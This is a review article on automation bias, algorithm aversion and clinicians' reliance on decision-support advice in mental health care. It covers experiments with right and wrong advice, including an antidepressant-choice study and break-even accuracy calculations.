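# Automation bias and distrust in clinical decision support for mental health care

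## How clinicians come to rely on automated advice, and why mental health care is a hard case

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice or information about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Older systems apply fixed rules, for example to warn about two drugs that should not be taken together. Many newer ones make predictions based on the records of earlier patients. In mental health care, a system may suggest an antidepressant or flag a risk of suicide, but the clinician still has to decide what to do. The same clinician can follow wrong advice from a tool on one occasion and reject correct advice from it on another.

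One example is TREAT, a decision aid for Dutch psychosis services. It displays a structured overview of the patient's results from routine outcome monitoring (questionnaires and measurements repeated to follow a patient's progress) and adds treatment recommendations from clinical guidelines. If a patient's scores suggest depression alongside psychosis, the screen shows the score and a recommended treatment, and the psychiatrist decides during the consultation whether to bring it up. Castelein, Roebroek and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of a computerized clinical decision aid on clinical decision-making*, studied 166 consultations at four institutions to see whether clinicians with TREAT discussed more of their patients' needs and agreed on more evidence-based treatment. In interviews for *Qualitative analysis of clinicians’ perspectives*, most clinicians found the tool easy to use and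 good for their consultations, but its recommendations did not seem to change most treatment decisions.

That last finding is hard to interpret. The clinicians may already have chosen what the guideline recommends, disregarded sound advice, or had good reason to think the advice did not fit the patient. Some of the recommended treatments were also not readily available. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases comes from aviation.

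### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work done with Mosier, distinguishes omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no prompt, from commission errors, in which they follow wrong automated advice, often with contrary information in plain view.

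In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flight task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student with the aid followed none of them.

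Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events, about 89 in 100 compared with 84 for students without it, because its many correct prompts outweighed the mistakes it caused. A tool can improve average performance while introducing new errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of automation bias.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched for the same effect across health care, aviation and other fields and included 74 of 13,821 papers. They could pool four health care experiments, none from psychiatry, that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who received none. The wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Three of the experiments involved reading electrocardiograms. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug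 infusions, so the computer output was not quite advice in the usual sense.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions did not come from a real product and the researchers chose the error rate, the figures measure how readers respond to what they believe is AI advice but cannot predict how often a working system will mislead them.

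Goddard and colleagues' review lists workload, task complexity, time pressure, trust, confidence and experience with the task as factors that affect automation bias. The effect of experience is mixed. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), the doctoral thesis that contains a longer version of the review, describes several studies in which experienced physicians relied less on the software and recognised bad advice more often. In another study it describes, people monitored a system less closely as they grew familiar with it.

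Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to rate advice lower or use it less because it comes from a machine, even when its quality is the same. The best-known demonstration is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, each followed by the true result. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if those forecasts had just been more accurate than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake.

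Their participants were students and online workers, so the result may not apply to doctors. But the question came from clinical research. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour found that algorithms had an average advantage of 10%. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on the formula and performed worse as a result.

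### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude to a system, and reliance is what the clinician does with its advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard treatment of the subject, defines trust as an attitude that people hold under uncertainty and vulnerability. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) adopts this definition for automated driving. Trust in this sense does not guarantee any particular behaviour, but according to Lee and See it guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. They distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not, from disuse, in which they reject its capabilities.

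People's opinion of a tool can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. The students in Skitka's study believed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. TREAT seems to show the reverse, because clinicians liked the tool but seldom changed their decisions because of it.

Distrust, an attitude of suspicion towards a system, may or may not be deserved. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) plots a system's actual trustworthiness against the user's belief about it, with the diagonal marking where the two match. Its example of too little trust is the medication alert that fires so often, and with so little reason, that clinicians override it by habit. But a doctor who distrusts an alert that has been wrong nine times out of ten may be right to dismiss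 it.

Research on clinicians has mostly measured trust as an attitude. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collected 27 studies, of which 16 were qualitative and four were cross-sectional surveys. Even the attitude is hard to measure. In the survey *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* (2026), the questions about trust concerned AI's future role, and most respondents agreed that AI will become an important component of mental health care, which they could believe while distrusting every current product.

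Studies that measure decisions have largely used people other than clinicians, who have mostly been studied through what they say. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 used novices.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

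Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject or ignore.

Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Three invented clinicians each accept 70 of them.

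| Clinician | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Acceptance rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 6 | 70% | 6 of 70 (9%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| B | 49 | 21 | 70% | 21 of 70 (30%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| C | 40 | 30 | 70% | 30 of 70 (43%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

Clinician A responds appropriately to 88 pieces of advice, B to 58 and C to 40. B's results are what we would expect from someone who accepted 70% of recommendations without reading them. C follows every piece of bad advice and rejects nearly half of the good. A hospital that logged only acceptances would see the same 70% rate for all three clinicians, and might take it as a good sign because it matches the tool's accuracy.

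Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate. The acceptance rate is then *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*. Even someone who knows *p* exactly cannot calculate *u* and *o* from the acceptance rate alone, because this is one equation with two unknowns. A rise in acceptance after a training course could mean that clinicians now follow more good advice, more bad advice, or both.

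The table counts every match between advice and decision as an effect of the advice, but the clinician may already have held that view. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that deal with this by recording an answer before the advice appears. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the one the system gave. Weight of advice, which is used for numerical answers, is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A psychiatrist who puts a patient's risk of relapse at 20%, sees a computed risk of 60% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25.

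In the four experiments that Goddard and colleagues pooled, people given wrong computer output made wrong decisions in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and people without it did so in 172 of 407 (42%). Most of the errors in the first group would therefore probably have happened anyway. For this reason, Goddard prefers to count the cases in which someone had the right answer, consulted the system and changed to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies of text-based systems. In one of those studies, clinicians answered 29% of cases correctly before consulting the system and 50% after, although they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

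None of these counts explains why somebody erred. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a careless user and leads people to prescribe more training, when several mechanisms can produce the same mistake. The objection is fair, and the term is best read as describing a decision without judging the person who made it.

### What is particular to mental health care

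These counts depend on knowing which advice was right. In psychiatry that is often the hardest part, and the same difficulty affects how clinicians treat the advice.

Few psychiatric diagnoses have a laboratory test. A radiologist who doubts a computer's prompt can look at the image again, and a biopsy may later settle the question, but a psychiatrist who doubts a suggested diagnosis can mostly just ask more questions. This could make psychiatrists rely more on automated advice, because people lean on advice when they are unsure of their own judgement. Goddard's thesis cites an experiment in which physicians accepted a system's advice more readily when they were less confident in their own diagnosis, though the experiment was not in mental health care and applying its result to psychiatrists is an inference. The lack of a test could equally make psychiatrists rely less on the advice, since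 a clinician who cannot check a recommendation has little reason to give up their own view.

The tools also perform worse where outcomes are vague, which gives clinicians some reason to be cautious. *Blocking the Reflection*, a 2026 review of computer models of individual patients, describes a model that predicts response to ten antidepressants from the data of 9,042 patients, and calls its accuracy promising. The model's area under the curve is 0.65, which means that, given one patient who will respond and one who will not, it ranks them correctly about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Clinicians do not yet use it, but anyone who followed every recommendation from such a model would make many commission errors.

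Feedback in psychiatry comes late or never. An antidepressant takes weeks to work, the patient may improve for some unrelated reason or stop attending, and nobody finds out what the other drug would have done. Dietvorst's participants saw the true answer after every forecast, so they saw the model err. A psychiatrist who hardly ever catches the software in a clear mistake may never develop the same aversion, but also hardly ever sees it proved right and so has little basis for justified confidence. Both points are arguments rather than findings, because the experiments behind them used tasks with quick and certain answers, which psychiatry lacks.

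Much of the evidence in mental health care is the patient's own account. The clinician hears the patient hesitate before answering and knows that last week's score followed a bereavement, while the software has only the score. That is a good reason to overrule the software at times, and doing so is not under-reliance when its advice is wrong for the patient. Over-reliance is harder to spot when a patient plays down their drinking both on the questionnaire and in the room, because the software and the clinician will reach the same wrong conclusion and their agreement will look like confirmation. This point is again based on reasoning, without a measurement of how often it happens.

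The relationship between clinician and patient is part of the treatment. Patients in the British focus groups of *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (2026) wanted any such tool to add to the consultation, not replace it, and they tied their trust to empathy and to seeing the same doctor. A clinician who senses this may keep the screen out of the conversation or play down what it shows. Some evidence from outside psychiatry supports this. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. Clinicians could also come to rely on the tool more. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, argues that dividing attention between client and screen overloads working memory and leads to shallower reasoning, and workload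 is one of the conditions in Goddard and colleagues' review. But van Zyl's article is a commentary that draws heavily on evidence from medicine and the general population. By contrast, the clinicians who used TREAT reported that the display gave them and their patients something to talk about.

### How thin the direct evidence is

Each of the four features could increase or decrease reliance, and only experiments with mental health clinicians can show which effect is stronger. Few such experiments exist. *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making* (Auf, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,217 articles for empirical studies of AI systems that had reached at least a realistic trial. The review included 12 of the 58 articles read in full, all from 2020 to 2022. Seven came from the United States and three from Canada, and depression was the most common subject.

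Not all twelve studies address how clinicians use automated advice. Several concern chatbots that people use on their own, such as Woebot for substance misuse, so no clinician receives advice. One is an experiment on how machine recommendations affect the choice of an antidepressant, and this kind of study can distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. The search ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so the studies don't cover clinicians' errors with today's language models.

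Tong, Lederman and D'Alfonso (2025) reviewed mental health professionals' experiences and views of decision support systems, including systems that don't use AI. They found 23 articles on 20 systems and reported that no earlier review had focused on these experiences and views. From the interviews, they identified four barriers to adoption, including limited computer or AI literacy, and three things that help. They also noted that psychologists and therapists need more systems designed for them. They could not combine the quantitative results because the studies measured different things in different ways, and they concluded that the field lacks valid quantitative methods for evaluating these systems from the professionals' point of view.

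## Choosing an antidepressant with right and wrong machine advice

The antidepressant experiment in Auf and colleagues' review is psychiatry's closest equivalent to Skitka's flight task. The researchers chose in advance which advice would be wrong, mixed it with correct advice and recorded what prescribers did. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) covers the answers of 220 clinicians in the United States, of whom 195 were psychiatrists and 18 worked in primary care. The clinicians had typically prescribed antidepressants for about ten years.

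Doctors choose antidepressants largely by trial and error. Two thirds of patients with major depression do not reach remission on their first treatment, and a third have still not reached it after up to four treatments, according to *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), the first report of the same experiment. Guidelines give little help with the second or third choice. A model that predicted which drug would suit a patient could be valuable if prescribers followed its good predictions and caught its bad ones.

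### What the prescribers saw

Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios online in random order. The scenarios reused five invented patients, with names and ages changed each time. Each scenario described the patient's age and job, how long the depression had lasted and one earlier antidepressant that had not worked. It also mentioned one medical problem that counted against certain drugs and another that was irrelevant to the choice.

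In five scenarios, the clinicians saw only information about the patient. In the other twelve, they also saw a list of five drugs with the recommended one at the top. The list included predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each drug for three months and how likely they were to stop taking it.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a model. They based it on the opinions of five psychopharmacologists (specialists in psychiatric drugs) with an average of 26 years in practice. The specialists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1), and the most common rating became the drug's score. Each list had five drugs. The top drug had a score of 1 in the right version and 0 in the wrong version, while the other four, all reasonable options, were the same in both. In one scenario, the wrong recommendation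 was venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had led to heart disease, although published guidelines recommend other drugs over it for such patients.

Eight of the twelve recommendations were right and four were wrong. They came with four kinds of explanation:

- No explanation.
- A placebo explanation, which stated only that recommendations were based on patients' ICD-9 codes (standard codes for diagnoses). It looked like a reason but gave the clinician nothing to judge the advice by.
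- A feature-based explanation, which listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- A heuristic-based explanation, which gave prescribing rules of thumb relevant to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Two specialists had compiled the rules.

After each choice, the clinicians rated their confidence in it and how much the recommendation had helped.

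### A small gain and a larger loss

The study's accuracy score is the average rating of the drugs clinicians picked. A clinician who always picked a fair drug would score 0.5, so a score of 0.357 does not mean that 35.7% of choices were correct.

The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The drop with wrong advice was statistically significant, but the gain with right advice was not. Over all twelve scenarios with advice, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, because eight of its recommendations scored 1 and four scored 0.

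The overall score of 0.356 is a weighted average of the scores with right advice (0.384) and wrong advice (0.299). Right advice was twice as common, so the calculation is (2 × 0.384 + 0.299) ÷ 3. The loss of 0.058 with wrong advice was larger than the gain of 0.027 with right advice, even when that gain is counted twice (0.054).

Clinicians also ignored much of the good advice. Anyone who accepted a right recommendation scored 1, so an average of 0.384 means they accepted at most 38% of the right recommendations. Some who rejected the recommendation may have picked another drug that the experts also rated best, which is hardly an error. But the other drugs on the list should also have helped. If "reasonable" means a rating of at least 0.5, a clinician who picked one of the other four at random would have scored at least 0.5, well above the participants' average.

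We cannot calculate an over-reliance rate the same way, because a clinician who scored 0 after wrong advice may have chosen a bad drug other than the one recommended. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the advice replaced choices of average quality. On that assumption, wrong advice changed about 16% of decisions (0.058 ÷ 0.357) and right advice about 4% (0.027 ÷ 0.643). Right advice may have changed fewer decisions because the clinicians who would accept it had often thought of the drug already.

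The clinicians' confidence was not a useful sign of their errors. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, with no significant differences. They rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than right advice, 3.40 against 3.52. Some of them evidently noticed a problem, but their choices still got worse.

### How often the advice must be right

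These scores allow a calculation of how accurate the advice would have to be for clinicians to break even. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right. Clinicians who use the system will average 0.384*p* + 0.299(1 − *p*), and this equals their unaided 0.357 when

*p* = (0.357 − 0.299) ÷ (0.384 − 0.299) = 0.058 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 0.68.

On these figures, advice has to be right about 68% of the time to help on average. The simulated system was right 67% of the time, which is why the clinicians did about as well with its advice as without it.

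The estimate is very uncertain because the gain from right advice is so small. If the true gain were zero, no level of accuracy could make up for the harm done by wrong advice. The published confidence intervals give a 95% range for the break-even point of about 34% to beyond 100%. This range is rough because it treats the three averages as independent, although the same people produced all three. The 2019 report scored the same answers on a scale from 0 to 3, with averages of 1.691 without advice, 1.754 with right advice and 1.573 with wrong advice. Those figures put the break-even point at 65%. The two estimates agree because they come from the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

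A better model would not have helped these clinicians much. If they had responded the same way to advice that was always right, they would have averaged 0.384, an improvement of only about 4% of the distance from their unaided score to a perfect one. With a real product, they might learn over time that the advice was good and follow it more often. To prevent participants from forming a view of the system's accuracy, the researchers labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model. The scores therefore describe how prescribers treat advice from an unfamiliar source.

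### Which explanations helped

The table gives the average score for each type of explanation. The last column combines the scores for right and wrong recommendations in the experiment's two-to-one ratio.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

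The type of explanation made no significant difference when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, only the feature-based explanation lowered clinicians' scores significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that this was because the explanation was brief, since earlier research found that people consider simple explanations more probable. The heuristics contained more information, and in principle a rule about when to avoid a drug could alert a prescriber to a bad recommendation.

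The experiment clearly shows that feature-based explanations failed to protect prescribers from wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether they made prescribers' choices worse. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite it as evidence that specific explanations seem to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. But the significant comparison was between wrong advice with a feature-based explanation and no advice at all. To isolate the effect of the explanation, we have to compare 0.262 with 0.298, the score for wrong advice without an explanation. The difference is 0.036, and the published intervals imply a rough 95% range from −0.03 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no effect.

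The ranking of the other explanations is just as uncertain. Heuristics have the best combined score, but each average in the table has a margin of error of about 0.04 or 0.05, which is larger than any difference in the last column.

### Familiarity with machine learning

Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Yet greater familiarity correlated with higher ratings of the advice's usefulness (0.317) and slightly more confidence (0.129). It also correlated with somewhat lower accuracy (−0.188).

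One explanation is that people who know how these models fail admire the technology but do not act on its advice. Since most of the advice was right, that would be under-reliance, similar to the case of TREAT.

Another possible explanation is that some participants answered carelessly. Someone who picked at random from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, which is suspiciously close to 5%. The researchers recruited participants over two days in August 2019 through social media and word of mouth, and gave each a $20 gift card. They excluded people with less than a year of prescribing experience, people who named no specialty and people outside the United States. These criteria would not catch someone who invented a specialty or clicked through the scenarios quickly. It is also odd that 44% of a sample made up mostly of psychiatrists claimed in 2019 to be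 very or extremely familiar with machine learning. This doesn't prove that anyone answered carelessly. If some did, their answers would have pulled every average towards the same value, and the real effects of both right and wrong advice would be larger than the published ones.

### What counted as the right drug

The whole calculation depends on the five specialists' ratings of which drugs were best. The specialists were experienced prescribers in the northeastern United States, and no patient took any of the drugs. On the 0-to-3 scale, the clinicians' unaided average was 1.691, between "poor" and "reasonable". Either American prescribers make rather poor choices, or the specialists had preferences that competent colleagues do not share. Without patient outcomes, there is no way to tell which. If the second is true, some of the "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" in the results is ordinary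 professional disagreement.

The wrong recommendations were also ones that clinicians could detect. A prescriber who read about the heart disease and remembered the guidelines could reject venlafaxine, much as Skitka's students could check their gauges. A real model will often be wrong in a way the notes don't reveal, by recommending an acceptable drug that turns out not to work for the patient. Clinicians would presumably find those errors harder to catch, though each might do less harm.

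The participants also could not question the patient, combine two drugs or suggest psychotherapy, as they normally would when unsure. The display included predictions for each drug, but the researchers did not vary how certain the system appeared to be. In the same group's later design work, clinicians said that explanations should be available on demand and should address conflicts between a prediction and standard care.

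### Later evidence on wrong advice

A later review supports the finding that wrong advice harms clinicians' decisions. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately, nine found that wrong advice made performance worse.

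*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment in which physicians decided how much of an effective drug to give to patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. The classification was wrong, but most physicians gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive and then judged that the drug worked better for them. Neither their attitude to AI nor their view of the system's reliability made a difference. This fits Jacobs and colleagues' result that ratings of advice poorly predict its influence. It also suggests that seeing how patients fare will not always lead doctors to reject a wrong recommendation, because the recommendation can affect how they interpret what they see.

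The closest parallel to the antidepressant results comes from eye care. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, asked 87 optometrists which glaucoma patients needed an urgent referral. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with the AI, which scored 80% by itself. Unlike the simulated tool for antidepressants, this one helped, but the optometrists gained less than half of the improvement they would have made by always following it. Explanations did not raise their accuracy. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has made its prediction, made the optometrists more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

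### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Developers often add explanations to help clinicians spot the AI's mistakes. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, but one of these appears to be Jacobs and colleagues' own experiment, so it cannot count as new support. But two studies found that explanations of wrong advice had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust in it.

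Research on medical images is more favourable. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explainable AI, and 24 of 33 reported more trust or confidence. Many of the 34 studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help. When that help combined a prediction with an explanation, the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the change. In one of the review's examples, neurosurgical diagnosis improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations.

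*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) avoids this problem because the same 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. They were significantly more accurate with the explanations, whatever their level of experience. This is good evidence that explanations can help specialists who can check them against an image. But average accuracy does not show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or just accepted more right advice, and the two have very different implications for safety.

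Several experiments have now measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

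A larger experiment on skin conditions shows how machine advice can raise average accuracy while making people less accurate when the advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, each seeing ten right predictions and two wrong ones. Right predictions raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when shown with only a confidence level, and by 13.4 when shown with an explanation written by a language model. Wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6 and 21.1 points respectively.

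The break-even calculation from the antidepressant experiment also applies here. A prediction alone has to be right 63% of the time to do more good than harm, and a prediction with a written explanation 61%. The explanation hardly changed the break-even point, but it made people follow the advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was right ten times in twelve, the average gain was 7.7 points with the explanation and 4.8 without it. If the advice had been right only half the time, the explanation would have made the average loss larger.

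The 153 primary care physicians in the same study behaved differently. They had a harder task, naming the condition themselves, and Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice with a written explanation did not mislead them. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with a prediction without an explanation. Xu attributes the difference to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it, whereas lay people use the AI's reasons to form an opinion.

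This is the strongest evidence against a general worry about giving clinicians explanations, but the task may have made the doctors look more resistant to wrong advice than they were. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If Xu is right about the reason, the result also may not apply to choosing antidepressants. A psychiatrist choosing among two dozen drugs, with no firm favourite, may be in a position more like a lay person's than that of a doctor who recognises a rash.

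The doctors and the public both did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Jacobs and colleagues showed the recommendation together with the patient's description, so participants did not have to make their own choice first. Asking prescribers for a provisional choice first might have reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong advice, although it could also make them less willing to accept good advice.

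### Step-by-step reasoning from language models

The best recent evidence for explanations comes from a study of language models that set out their reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis.

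Radiologists went along with 30.4% of the model's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning. With the plain output, they went along with 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. With the ranked list, the figures were 63.3% and 80.0%. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but these figures seem to support that only in comparison with the ranked list.

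Part of the advantage came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, though this also left fewer cases.

The result for the ranked list is relevant to antidepressants because the prescribers in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment also saw five options. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis appeared further down the list. The radiologists who saw the list were the most likely to accept a wrong first diagnosis, despite having alternatives to consider. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else.

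Lack and colleagues go further and want developers to stop presenting a model's reasoning to users as an explanation. They argue that the displayed steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, and that even an accurate account of a wrong answer does not ensure that the reader will reject it. They would rather rely on clinical studies of how well a tool performs and when it tends to fail, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. The evidence supports their doubts about whether explanations help clinicians detect errors, but it does not support removing every explanation. Some explanations make clinicians more willing to accept good advice, and the prescribers studied by Jacobs and colleagues ignored most of the good advice they received.

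### Antidepressants again

In the newest experiment on antidepressant choice, *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) had 22 physicians, 13 of them psychiatrists, choose a drug for three invented patients before and after seeing simulated predictions. For each of five drugs, the system displayed the chance of remission and the risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. In one version, the physicians saw only these probabilities. In another, the system also ranked the drugs according to how much each outcome mattered for that patient, using weights agreed by three senior psychiatrists. In the third, the physicians set the weights themselves with sliders.

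The physicians changed their first choice in 33.3% of cases (about six decisions) with the sliders, 26.3% (about five) with the probabilities alone and 15.8% (about three) with the experts' weights. These differences could easily be due to chance. The physicians also rated the sliders most useful, and one objected that weighing up outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing".

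Their reports were again a poor measure of what they did. More than half said the plain probabilities had changed their choice, about twice the recorded rate, although the researchers had not recorded a first choice for some cases. Unlike Jacobs and colleagues, Kleinerman and colleagues could see who switched, but they included no wrong predictions, so a switch could be a sensible correction or the start of over-reliance.

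## Trust before use: the "AI" label and information about the model

Everyone in the antidepressant experiment believed that the advice came from a machine-learning model, so the results cannot show whether prescribers would have treated the same advice differently if it had been attributed to a colleague. To find out, researchers have to change only the stated source of the advice, which is also the fairest test of algorithm aversion.

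### The same advice under two labels

Researchers at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital published an experiment of this kind in 2023. Eighty-three psychiatrists and psychiatry residents took part online, and 74 finished. Most were residents with less than six years of clinical experience, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. They followed one fictional patient, a woman with moderate depression and social anxiety disorder, through four outpatient visits. For each visit, they read the full clinical note and looked at a dashboard that charted her symptoms, suicide risk and medication, summarized the note, and gave a treatment recommendation.

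One randomly chosen group learned that AI had generated the summaries and recommendations. The other group learned that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them. The text was identical for both groups, and some of it was deliberately wrong:

| Visit | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right: continue the current medication |
| 2 | Right | Wrong: lower the dose, although the patient was improving on it |
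| 3 | Wrong: leaves out side effects and major stresses in her life | Right: prescribe something for the side effects |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

Correct recommendations agreed with clinical guidelines, and incorrect ones contradicted them. Participants rated each summary from 1 to 5 on how accurate and useful it was, how well it covered the important information, and how confident they were in using it. For each recommendation, they rated how far they agreed with it and how confident they were that it was right for the patient. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score per summary and one per recommendation. The AI label lowered the scores. The researchers had expected it to raise them, because clinicians in earlier studies had spoken well of such tools.

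| | "AI" | "Psychiatrist" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 | 0.41 |
| Right recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 | 0.48 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 | 0.11 |

Whether the content was correct affected ratings more than the label did. Participants rated correct recommendations 1.57 points higher than incorrect ones, about three times the largest effect of the label. For summaries, the two effects were closer in size because the difference between correct and incorrect ones was only 0.65 points. Psychiatrists may disagree about what belongs in a summary, whereas most know not to cut the dose of a drug that is working.

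### Why a penalty on right advice matters

The AI label significantly lowered the ratings of correct recommendations but not those of wrong ones. If decisions followed the same pattern, the label would lead clinicians to reject more correct advice (under-reliance) without leading them to accept less wrong advice (over-reliance). General suspicion of machines is easier to defend when it also applies to wrong advice, because it then prevents some errors.

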